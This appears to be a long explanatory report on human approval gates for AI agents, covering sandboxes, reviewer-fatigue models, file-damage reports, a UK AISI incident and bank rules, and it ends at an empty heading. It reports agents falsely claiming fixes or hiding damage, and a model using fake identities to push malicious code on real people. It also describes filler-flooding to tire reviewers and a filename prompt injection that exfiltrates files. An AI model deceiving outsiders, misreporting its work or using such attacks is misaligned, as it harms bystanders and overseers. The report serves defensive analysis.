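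Each destination the sandbox permits gives the agent a way to affect outside systems without triggering a check at the boundary. GitLab, which sells its own sandboxed agent, warns that an agent that takes over an approved service can also use that service's connections. If GitLab's software can't set up the sandbox, the task runs without it and records a warning, unless an administrator has chosen to make such tasks fail. A team that relies on the boundary to decide what gets reviewed should choose that setting, because otherwise a task can run with neither the sandbox nor the review.

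### OpenAI's cautions and later changes

Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In tests, people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands the user had not approved. OpenAI also does not present it as a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions. The company recommends separate monitoring for these risks.

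OpenAI later tightened the sandbox boundary in several ways. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed `--full-auto`, a shortcut that many scripts used to run Codex in the sandbox without approval prompts, and retired an approval policy that asked before any command outside a trusted set. On Linux and Windows, the sandbox also now blocks forbidden paths when enforcement fails. A September 2026 code change listed by Navigara lets administrators require Auto-review for particular models and replace Full Access with the ordinary sandbox.

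Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has not made automated review the general default. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a page of its Chinese-language documentation from September 2026, recommends starting with manual approval for most tasks. In the desktop app, users must enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it, and the app warns that Auto-review can make mistakes. Users who leave those settings unchanged still get a prompt whenever an action would cross the sandbox boundary. If their work resembled OpenAI's snapshot, they would answer about 720 prompts for every 10,000 actions, and probably more, because the default sandbox is narrower than the one OpenAI itself uses.

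## Two models of how often to ask a person

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's sandbox both cut the number of approval prompts, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a figure for how many prompts a person can answer well. Two mathematical models approach that question. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) calculates how many dangerous actions get past a reviewer who tires. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a task takes depending on when the user stops to check the agent's work.

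### Risk scores and unequal costs

In Turan's model, an automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the guard escalates it to a person, who decides whether it runs. A threshold of 0 escalates every action, and higher thresholds escalate fewer.

Turan chooses the threshold by putting a cost on each outcome.

| What the action is | Cost if it runs unreviewed | Cost if the guard asks a person |
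|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

These penalties determine how low the risk must be before the guard lets an action run. If an action is either safe or should be blocked, asking carries a penalty of 1 either way, while letting it run carries an expected penalty of 50 times the probability that it should be blocked. Asking therefore has the lower expected penalty whenever that probability is above 2%.

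Turan tested the guard on 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be difficult. Some looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages, and others were destructive commands hidden in encoded text. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Escalating almost every action to a person gave the lowest penalty.

Turan acknowledges that this result depends heavily on the chosen penalties. Asking about all 42 safe actions adds a penalty of 42, less than the 50 for missing one action that should be blocked. If the guard gives even one of the 31 actions that should be blocked a very low score, catching that action is worth asking about every safe one. The guard did underrate some dangerous actions, and it could catch them all only with a false-alarm rate of about 100%.

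The table also assumes that reviewers always answer correctly, because it includes no cost for their mistakes. Turan drops this assumption in the second step.

### A reviewer who tires

Turan describes the reviewer with this formula:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, and ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has been asked about so far. C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of actions they can review before they start to tire. After that, r falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches r_min, which Turan sets at 0.2.

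With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is still perfect at the 20th action, so r = 1. The 45th action is 20 past capacity, so r = 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. At the 100th, the subtraction would give −0.5, so the minimum applies and r = 0.2.

A guard that escalates very little lets some dangerous actions run without asking. As it escalates more, the person sees more of the dangerous actions but is tired by the time many of them arrive, and may approve them. The share let through is therefore U-shaped, falling at first as the guard escalates more and then rising again.

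A harmless prompt pushes every later action further down the queue. Suppose the guard adds one at the start of a long session. With a capacity of 25, the next 24 or so actions are unaffected, but each of the 40 after that is two percentage points less likely to be correctly refused. If two-thirds of those 40 are dangerous, as in Turan's set, about half a dangerous action more gets through on average because of that one prompt.

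| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best policy is to ask a person about roughly 80 of the 125 actions, which lets through about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones. Asking about all 125 lets through about 47.

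The reviewer's capacity matters at least as much as the threshold. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who reviews everything lets through 39% of the danger, slightly less than a reviewer with a capacity of 25 under the best possible threshold. Sharing the work helps even more. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, the formula implies that one person with a capacity of 25 who reviewed all 125 actions would let through about 52% of the danger, while two such people who each reviewed half would let through about 23%. A team that follows this model should consider adding a second reviewer before it spends weeks adjusting the threshold.

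The 64% isn't a target for other systems, because a reviewer's capacity is a fixed number of prompts, so the best share to escalate falls as the number of actions grows. On a day with 1,000 actions, escalating 64% would mean 640 prompts, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would answer almost all of them at the minimum reliability.

### Flooding the reviewer

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulates this with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. With a cautious guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless fillers produce about 44 prompts, and the malicious action that follows has a 40% chance of approval. A guard with a higher threshold escalates only 26% of routine actions, so the reviewer doesn't tire until the attacker has sent about 100 fillers. After about 250 fillers, the attack succeeds against this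 guard 80% of the time.

The comparison assumes that the malicious action scores above the threshold. A higher threshold makes that less certain, and an attacker who can disguise the action enough to keep its score below the threshold doesn't need to tire the reviewer first.

Limiting the number of prompts is a more direct defence. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested software kits for building agents and found no limit on waiting approvals in any of the seven where flooding could be measured. In five of them, a single model turn produced 20 approval requests. The paper's reference design allows one waiting request per session and three per user, merges identical retries, and locks out a requester after three denials. These limits keep the queue short but can delay legitimate work, since an agent that really needs four approvals has to wait.

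### What the curve leaves out

The U-shape follows from the assumption that reviewers get worse with each prompt, as Turan says. Nobody fitted the formula to data from real reviewers. The results also come from a single set of 125 coding actions that one person labelled, and 66% of them are dangerous. In ordinary work, dangerous actions might be one in 1,000. Each prompt about a harmless action would then lead reviewers to miss far fewer dangerous ones, but there would also be far more of these prompts.

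Turan takes the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which studies when software should pass a classification task to a person. The simulated person in that paper becomes more accurate over the early cases, then declines along an S-shaped curve. In the paper's three example curves, accuracy eventually falls towards 70%, 60% or 50%, not 20%. With a milder decline, asking about everything would do less damage, and the best share to escalate would probably be higher.

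Real reviewers also recover. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that a radiologist may get worse during the morning and improve after lunch. Turan's formula only counts upwards, so it describes one session without breaks.

Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The false-alarm rate therefore rose from about 17% to 28%. By this measure the radiologists flagged too much, whereas Turan assumes that tired people approve too much. The direction of the error may depend on which answer takes less effort or feels safer. A radiologist who is unsure can ask for another look, while a developer who wants to get on with the task can dismiss the prompt by clicking "allow".

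### Disagreement over what counts as risky

Measuring how much danger gates let through requires a list of dangerous actions, and people may not agree on that list. Turan had three reviewers label the same 125 actions and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. The result was 0.52, which is usually described as moderate agreement.

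The reviewers, however, were three personas played by a language model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Some of this disagreement arose because the personas were designed to differ in their tolerance for risk.

Human annotators have agreed more closely, though on other questions. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people judged the safety of each of 84 agent actions and were unanimous on 70. The researchers had already dropped scenarios with no clear user request. Trained experts who flagged harmful steps in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reached a kappa of 0.82. In Yan's study, three annotators who read only the tools' descriptions reached 0.89 on whether a tool handles sensitive data and whether it affects anyone besides the user.

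These figures suggest that people can largely agree on what an action does and whether it causes harm, at least with written guidelines and without the most ambiguous cases. Whether an action is worth an interruption is harder to agree on, because it also depends on how much risk someone will accept. A guard that followed Turan's cautious persona would ask about 80 of the 125 actions, while one that followed the pragmatic persona would ask about 38, a large difference for a reviewer with a capacity of 25. The organisation therefore has to decide how much risk it accepts before it can set the threshold, even if it has a better risk score.

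### A reviewer who misses most dangers from the start

In Turan's model, a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, and an exhausted one still catches 20% of dangerous commands. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse than that even when fresh, catching about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Using the measured rates changes the model's recommendation. The table below compares asking about all 125 actions with asking only about the 83 dangerous ones, as an ideal guard would. It assumes that the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue and that the testers' catch rate drops from 17% to 5% after exactly 50 prompts.

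| Reviewer | Dangerous actions let through if asked about all 125 | Let through if asked only about the 83 dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|
| Turan's formula, capacity 25 | 43 | 31 |
| 17% for 50 prompts, then 5% | 75 | 73 |
| 17% throughout, with no fatigue | 69 | 69 |

With Turan's reviewer, perfect selection stops 12 more dangerous actions. With the measured reviewer, it stops two more, and 69 of the 83 dangerous actions would still go through even without fatigue. Asking less often is still slightly better, but how often the guard asks has almost no effect on safety. Large gains would have to come from improving what the reviewer sees or from stopping actions without asking anyone. Turan's calculation leaves out automatic blocking, since the guard can only let an action run or escalate it.

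The measured rates are probably too pessimistic for this queue, where two in three actions are dangerous, because people have caught more bad actions in tests where such actions were common. The true figures for most workplaces probably lie between the first two rows.

Yan's experiment is a small test of whether fewer prompts make people more careful. Participants who set standing rules saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for those asked about every action, but the share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. This doesn't refute the fatigue model, because the two designs differed in other ways and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. But the result shows that cutting prompts by 40% isn't enough by itself to improve the remaining decisions.

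An organisation can replace the assumed curve with its own measurements. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and risk tier, and pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load gets too high. It also recommends adding known-bad actions to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. A hundred of these tests would measure a catch rate of 17% to within about seven percentage points. To detect a decline, the organisation would have to test reviewers both early and late in the session. The test actions must never be able to run, since reviewers will approve some of them.

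### The cost of finding an error late

Zhou and colleagues ask how to finish a long task correctly in the least time, leaving aside whether any step is dangerous. An early mistake may spoil everything after it if the user checks only at the end, but the interruptions from checking after every step may take longer than doing the work by hand.

In an initial study, eight people supervised real agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. When the final result looked wrong, participants usually read the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent what to fix and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

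The model turns this behaviour into an expected time. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. In the simplest case, every step takes the same time and has the same probability p of being right. The expected time to finish the task is then:

t_confirm + p^(j−i) × V(j) + Σ p^(m−i−1) × (1 − p) × [(m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + V(m − 1)]

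The sum runs over every step m, from i + 1 to j, at which the first error could occur. V(x) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified everything up to step x.

The first term, t_confirm, is the time taken by interrupting the user. The second covers the case in which all the steps since the last check were right. The sum covers the cases in which one was wrong. The user then has to inspect steps to find the error and explain the correction, and the agent has to redo the work. Inspection and rework both take longer when checks are far apart. To find the best schedule, Zhou and colleagues work backwards from the last step, choosing the next check that minimizes total time for each possible starting point.

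A 12-step image-editing task shows the trade-off. In the researchers' simulations for this kind of task, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and nobody checks until the end, it has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. With a check after step 4, it redoes only three steps, which takes 30 seconds, so the net saving is 70 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 11, the same check saves the user 12 seconds of inspecting the first four steps again, a net saving of 2 seconds. If there is no mistake, the check wastes 10 seconds.

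The best schedule also depends on where mistakes are likely. In one simulation, steps 6 to 9 of a 16-step task were less reliable than the others, and the model's schedule had checks closer together around those steps.

### The 48-person experiment

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people from a university community supervised a simulated agent with speed and mistakes that the researchers had set in advance. Each person did all three tasks in the table under both schedules. The table's second-to-last column is calculated from the two columns before it.

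| Task | Steps | Chance that each step is right | Chance that the whole run is right | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 34% | 17.44% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 32% | 7.46% |
| Playing a cooking game | 16 | 93% | 31% | 15.64% |

Across the three tasks, the average time fell 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Most also disagreed that the checks had disrupted their work.

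Intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29% when the error happened early and by about 2% when it happened in the middle. When it happened late, they increased the total time by 4.5%, because the extra checks took more time than they saved.

Much of the saving came from the agent's rework, which fell by 22%. People spent 17% less time inspecting steps to find the error, but more time on confirmations overall. Each confirmation took 38% less time because participants had to think only about the most recent steps. Users who do something else while the agent works may care more about the number of interruptions than the total time, so they would gain less.

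The 13.54% also comes only from runs in which the agent made a mistake. Each participant did one extra run without a mistake, but it wasn't part of a matched pair. Suppose that intermediate checks add 20 seconds to an error-free run and save 36 seconds in a run with a mistake. They would save time on average only if more than about 36% of runs contained a mistake. The model's settings imply a mistake in about two-thirds of runs, which meets that condition, but a more reliable agent might not meet it.

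### Why not check every step

The experiment supports some checks during a task, but it compared them only with a single check at the end, not with a check at every step. The evidence against checking every step comes from simulations with the same settings. Zhou and colleagues gave each step a fixed chance of being followed by a check, varied that chance so that the expected number of checks ranged from about one per task to one per step, and ran each version 5,000 times. In all three tasks, the average time fell and then rose as checks became more frequent. With few checks, the agent had to redo long stretches of work, and with a check at almost every step, the checking took too long. The model's own schedule was slightly faster than the best of these random ones.

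The right number of checks falls quickly as agents improve. For a 16-step task, the model's best schedule has a check at nearly every step if the agent gets each step right 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it has only a final check, although the agent would still make a mistake somewhere in about 15% of runs. A schedule that suited the agents of 2025 may therefore include too many checks today, so designers should recalculate it from the current agent's logs.

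Users' impressions are a poor substitute for those logs. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as filling a shopping cart, but agents often failed at that task.

The simulations also assume that a person who checks always notices an error and never tires. In the eight-person study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials, and the main experiment lasted only about 15 minutes. Fatigue would make checking every step look worse. If users could answer 25 prompts before tiring, as in the middle row of Turan's results, they could complete about two 12-step tasks when checking every step, or eight when checking three times per task.

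A model that counts only time can't be used to decide where to put a gate before an irreversible action. Its checks cover steps the agent has already taken, on the assumption that the agent can redo any of them. If the agent emails the wrong person in step 3, a check after step 4 comes too late. The harm also doesn't depend on how many steps follow the email, so a reliable agent that needs no other check during the task may still need one just before it clicks "send". Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

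## Damage done by agents to files and to outsiders

Turan and Zhou and colleagues had to assume how much harm an agent's mistakes do. Records of real damage give a better idea of what gates need to catch. Most public records come from users whose files an agent damaged, but in a set of British government tests, agents acted against people who had nothing to do with the work.

### 290 reports of damaged files

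*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of programming agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without prompts.) Of these, 205 were issues posted on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

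The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrations of a possible attack), and 83 weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated harm). They studied the first 100 reports by hand to define labels for causes and effects. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They don't say how often the agent's labels were wrong, so the counts are approximate.

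Among the incidents and exploits, the most common damage was overwriting files with bad content (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaks of secrets such as passwords (17%). Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. Treating file changes as reversible would have been a mistake in many of these cases, although people are probably more likely to report a loss they couldn't repair.

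The agents did not reliably report the damage. In 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% they made false claims, such as reporting fixes they hadn't made.

Zhong and colleagues traced 218 reports to the software around the model, including its filters and sandbox, 168 to the model's own mistakes, and 105 to the user's review. Many reports had more than one cause. Of the 105, 80 involved auto-approval, as when a user turns off approval prompts, and 31 involved a prompt that gave the user too little information, so six must have involved both.

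These numbers don't show that failures of review cause a third of the damage agents do, because some of the reports describe weaknesses that hadn't hurt anyone, and nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from. Auto-approval appears in 28% of the reports, but about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the prompts off. If users of other agents behaved similarly, auto-approval would appear in roughly that share of reports even if it made no difference to safety. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex also can't show which is more dangerous, because one may have more users, or users who complain more in public.

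Collections like this also leave out most of the occasions when a gate worked, since most people would have no reason to report damage that didn't happen. In one of the few exceptions, a user asked Copilot, GitHub's programming agent, to move a file. Copilot proposed deleting the whole folder, and the approval prompt prevented the deletion.

### A prompt that hid the effect

Another Copilot report shows how a prompt can fail even if the user reads it. The security company Tenable showed that an attacker could put instructions for the agent in a file's name. When Copilot's agent worked on a project containing that file, it followed the instructions and tried to run `python3 setup.py`. Developers often run this command because `setup.py` is a common name for a script that installs a Python project. In this project, the script sent files from the user's computer to the attacker's server.

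Like `npm run analyze` in the browser game, the command doesn't show what its script will do. The script has an external effect even though the command appears to have none, and the effect is irreversible because nobody can take back data that an attacker has copied.

In another case, a Claude Code user's agent repeatedly used `rm -rf` to delete configuration files, and the user approved the command each time without reading the prompt. That prompt contained the necessary information, so fewer prompts or an automatic block might have helped. By contrast, `python3 setup.py` would be just as unclear to a rested user with fewer prompts to review.

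Some approval prompts don't show the whole command. According to one report, Codex displayed only the first of several commands joined by `&&`, which runs the next command if the previous one succeeds. A user who read the entire prompt could still approve commands it didn't show.

Too much text can have a similar effect. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it wrote a multi-line shell script with its own error checks. The approval prompt included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part of the script that changed the file. Accepting would allow any edit made with `sed -i`, not just the one the user requested. An uninformative prompt can therefore lead to an overly broad allow rule as well as a bad approval.

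### Showing effects and keeping changes recoverable

Zhong and colleagues propose YoloFS, which, like Caper, reports what a command does to files. It works in the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files, because every file change passes through it. YoloFS keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, it gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and lets the agent return to an earlier state.

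Holding back changes doesn't help if the agent reads a secret, so YoloFS prompts the user before a command opens a file the user hasn't yet allowed or blocked. The prompt names the file and shows whether the command is trying to read or change it. If an installation script tries to read the user's private login key, seeing that in the prompt is a much better clue that something is wrong than seeing only `python3 setup.py`.

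The researchers tested this with 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. One code formatter, for example, also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight projects and accepted the changes as part of the job in the other three. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which Claude Code took to be normal.

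Those three sets of changes were still on hold, so a user could have rejected them. But no person took part in the test; software answered the prompts. The results show that an agent can use a list of effects well, but they don't show that a person reviewing the list at the end would catch what the agent missed. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easy to spot. In one of the researchers' speed tests, the final set of changes covered more than 100,000 files, a list too long for anyone to review line by line.

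On 112 routine tasks, each involving a single file operation, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. It completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. Almost all of the reduction in responses came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS did not prompt the user. Codex, which uses a sandbox, also averaged 0.4, so a sandbox can reduce prompts just as much. The advantage of YoloFS over Codex is that its prompts name the file at stake.

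### Live-internet tests at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents acting against outsiders in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge such as finding protected data in a simulated network. AISI had given them live internet access so they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents used this access to take a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

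| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

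AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect. Even a failed attempt burdens the people it targets, because they have to work out that a stranger is deceiving them. AISI contacted the affected people only afterward.

AISI had no gate to stop these actions before they affected outsiders. The activity began on July 25. Security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour, but the agents had already contacted outsiders. The first effective gate for the malicious code was the maintainer's review. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Logs helped its staff reconstruct the incident, but logging is too light a gate for actions that immediately affect outsiders.

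The test conditions made this behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and the agents' assigned task was itself a simulated attack. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within the rules. No one had specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such actions are elsewhere.

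Unlike the collection of file reports, these tests have a known total number of runs, but ten out of 122 is still not a useful rate for other settings. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs weren't fully independent because later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations. That is one in 47,000, compared with about one in five for Mythos 5 at AISI. Anthropic's agents were supposed to have no internet access, and reached it through a configuration error. Most of the 141,006 runs therefore probably gave the agent no opportunity to affect outsiders, and a rate based only on the runs that did would be more useful.

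Later experiments tested whether an agent's own judgment could protect outsiders. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often carried out the attack even in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the attack rate didn't fall when the researchers told the model its target was a real person unconnected with the test.

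*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Newer models did better, but AISI couldn't rule out that they had recognised the test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). An agent may still take an action when it can correctly say who the action would hurt, so asking the agent can't replace a gate it doesn't control.

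AISI later tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Why the user's consent is not enough

Zhong and colleagues didn't record who bore each loss, but most of the reports describe damage to the user's own files, such as a day's uncommitted work or a folder of family photos. The person harmed was usually the one who had approved the action or turned off the prompts. That person had a reason to be careful and was entitled to take the risk.

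In one of the exceptions, Claude Code reportedly rewrote the history of another contributor's branch and force-pushed it. Such cases may be more common than the collection suggests, because a colleague or customer harmed by someone else's agent may not know which product was responsible, let alone report it to the developer.

In the AISI case, the attack would have harmed the maintainer and anyone who installed the project. AISI's staff had approved the internet access that made the attack possible, but not the attack itself. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. The maintainer had no say in that decision. A user who writes a broad allow rule may likewise be accepting a risk for people who don't know the rule exists.

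A simple calculation shows how this can distort an approval. Let B be what the user gains by letting an action run without further checks, and p the probability that it goes wrong. The user then approves it if:

B > p × (L_user + w × L_others)

L_user is the user's own loss if the action goes wrong, and L_others is everyone else's. The weight w is how much the user cares about a dollar lost by someone else, compared with a dollar they lose themselves.

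Suppose an agent wants to release a change to a software library. Skipping a check saves the user $50 of time, but there is a 1% chance of a fault that would cost the user $100 and other people $20,000. The expected loss is $1 for the user and $200 for the others. A user who ignores other people's losses approves the release without checking, because $50 is more than $1. The user would stop to check only if they counted each dollar lost by others as more than about 25 cents of their own. Even a considerate user may get this wrong, because the approval prompt doesn't show how many people use the library.

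A gate should therefore assess harm to others separately and not let the user's consent override that assessment. Under Claude Code's rules, a user can authorise a force-push by specifically asking for it. That is reasonable if the branch contains only the user's work. If it contains a colleague's work, the user's request is no evidence that the colleague agrees. The heavier gate would require approval from the colleague or from someone responsible for the shared repository.

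eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* recommends human approval for code changes and external communications. This would put a gate before the actions that affected outsiders in AISI's tests. But if the approver is the user who wants the task finished, the outsider's interests depend on someone who may underrate them.

However, it isn't practical for an agent to ask every affected outsider for consent. People send emails and propose code changes without asking permission first, and constant requests would give the recipients approval fatigue too. Open-source projects generally invite proposals from strangers, and their maintainers can reject an honest one with little effort. An ordinary prompt or an automated check may be enough for that kind of contact.

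No such invitation covers hidden malicious code or invented reviewers. The user can't supply the missing permission, so the gate should refuse these actions however clearly the user asks. Refusing outright also adds no approval prompts for anyone to review. Organisations sometimes hire security professionals to test their defences with deceptive attacks. For that work, the gate should require authorisation from the target organisation, because the tester's approval doesn't show that the target has agreed.

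## Human approval in banks and large companies

When an agent works for a bank, its mistakes often harm customers who never agreed to the risk. If it unfairly refuses a loan or wires money to a fraudster, the customer and the regulator will expect somebody to answer for the decision. This is partly why banks require a person to approve such actions. But an approver who clicks without reading doesn't protect the customer, so a bank needs to know whether its approvals stop wrong actions.

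### Singapore's guidelines and its framework for agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on October 7, 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and MAS expects stronger controls where the risk is higher, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* explains that basic policies are enough for drafting emails or summarising internal meetings, while decisions on credit and insurance need much closer scrutiny. Institutions should also consider how much autonomy they have given the AI.

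The expectations on governance and risk assessment apply from October 2027. Those on human oversight apply a year later, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents, so banks already using agents must place their gates before that guidance exists.

In a draft published in November 2025, MAS asked institutions to account for reviewers' decision fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, Mondaq reports. Overseers would also need technical understanding and real authority, according to Fintech News Singapore, so a clerk who has no power to hold up a payment wouldn't qualify.

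Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which MAS published with banks and technology firms in July 2026, covers individual actions by agents that act on their own, such as initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that before an action runs, software checks the agent's identity and delegated authority, the institution's controls and the risk thresholds. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* lists four possible outcomes: deny, escalate (which brings in a person), auto-execute and observe.

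Suppose a bank lets an agent pay suppliers up to $10,000 at a time. A $4,000 payment to a regular supplier could run automatically, while the same payment to a new account could go to a person for approval. The software could deny a $400,000 payment because it exceeds the agent's limit. The two $4,000 payments have the same external effect and are equally hard to reverse, but there is weaker evidence that the payment to the new account is going to the right place.

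SAFR is a proposal, not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation (Baker McKenzie, 2026). A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes trials in payments, treasury, wealth management and compliance review. The trials could show whether the thresholds send the right cases to people, but a bank would still have to measure how well those people decide.

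Banks in the United States have less official guidance. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk. Hsu, a former head of one of those agencies, and colleagues say this created a vacuum in supervisory expectations, which their proposal would begin to fill.

### The European Union's oversight requirement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the Act expects overseers to stay alert to automation bias and to be able to spot anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or reverse it, and intervene.

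These requirements don't require an approval prompt before every action. A bank might meet several of them by giving trained staff readable explanations, a way to stop the system and the power to reverse its decisions. It is harder to show that reviewers are alert to automation bias, because a reviewer with a training certificate may still accept the system's answer without thinking on the fortieth case of the day.

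The EU postponed these duties in 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that the high-risk rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act lists, including credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Hsu and colleagues point out that the Act requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy, so a bank still has to work out what counts as a real approval and how to prove it.

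### The cost of review

McKinsey, the consulting firm, found that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent, while model usage fees made up 20% to 25%. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites these figures in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. On those figures, halving the cost of review would cut variable costs by at least 35%, compared with at most 12.5% from halving the price of the model.

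The figures describe one kind of agent, and oversight may make up a high share of the cost partly because the model is cheap. They also leave out the losses that review prevents. But costs like these may tempt a bank to remove a checkpoint without finding out what reviewers catch there. Wei You Pan suggests collecting evidence on where reviewers catch serious problems or change what the agent does, and where they only add delay. A bank might still keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

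### Approval as a claim that can fail

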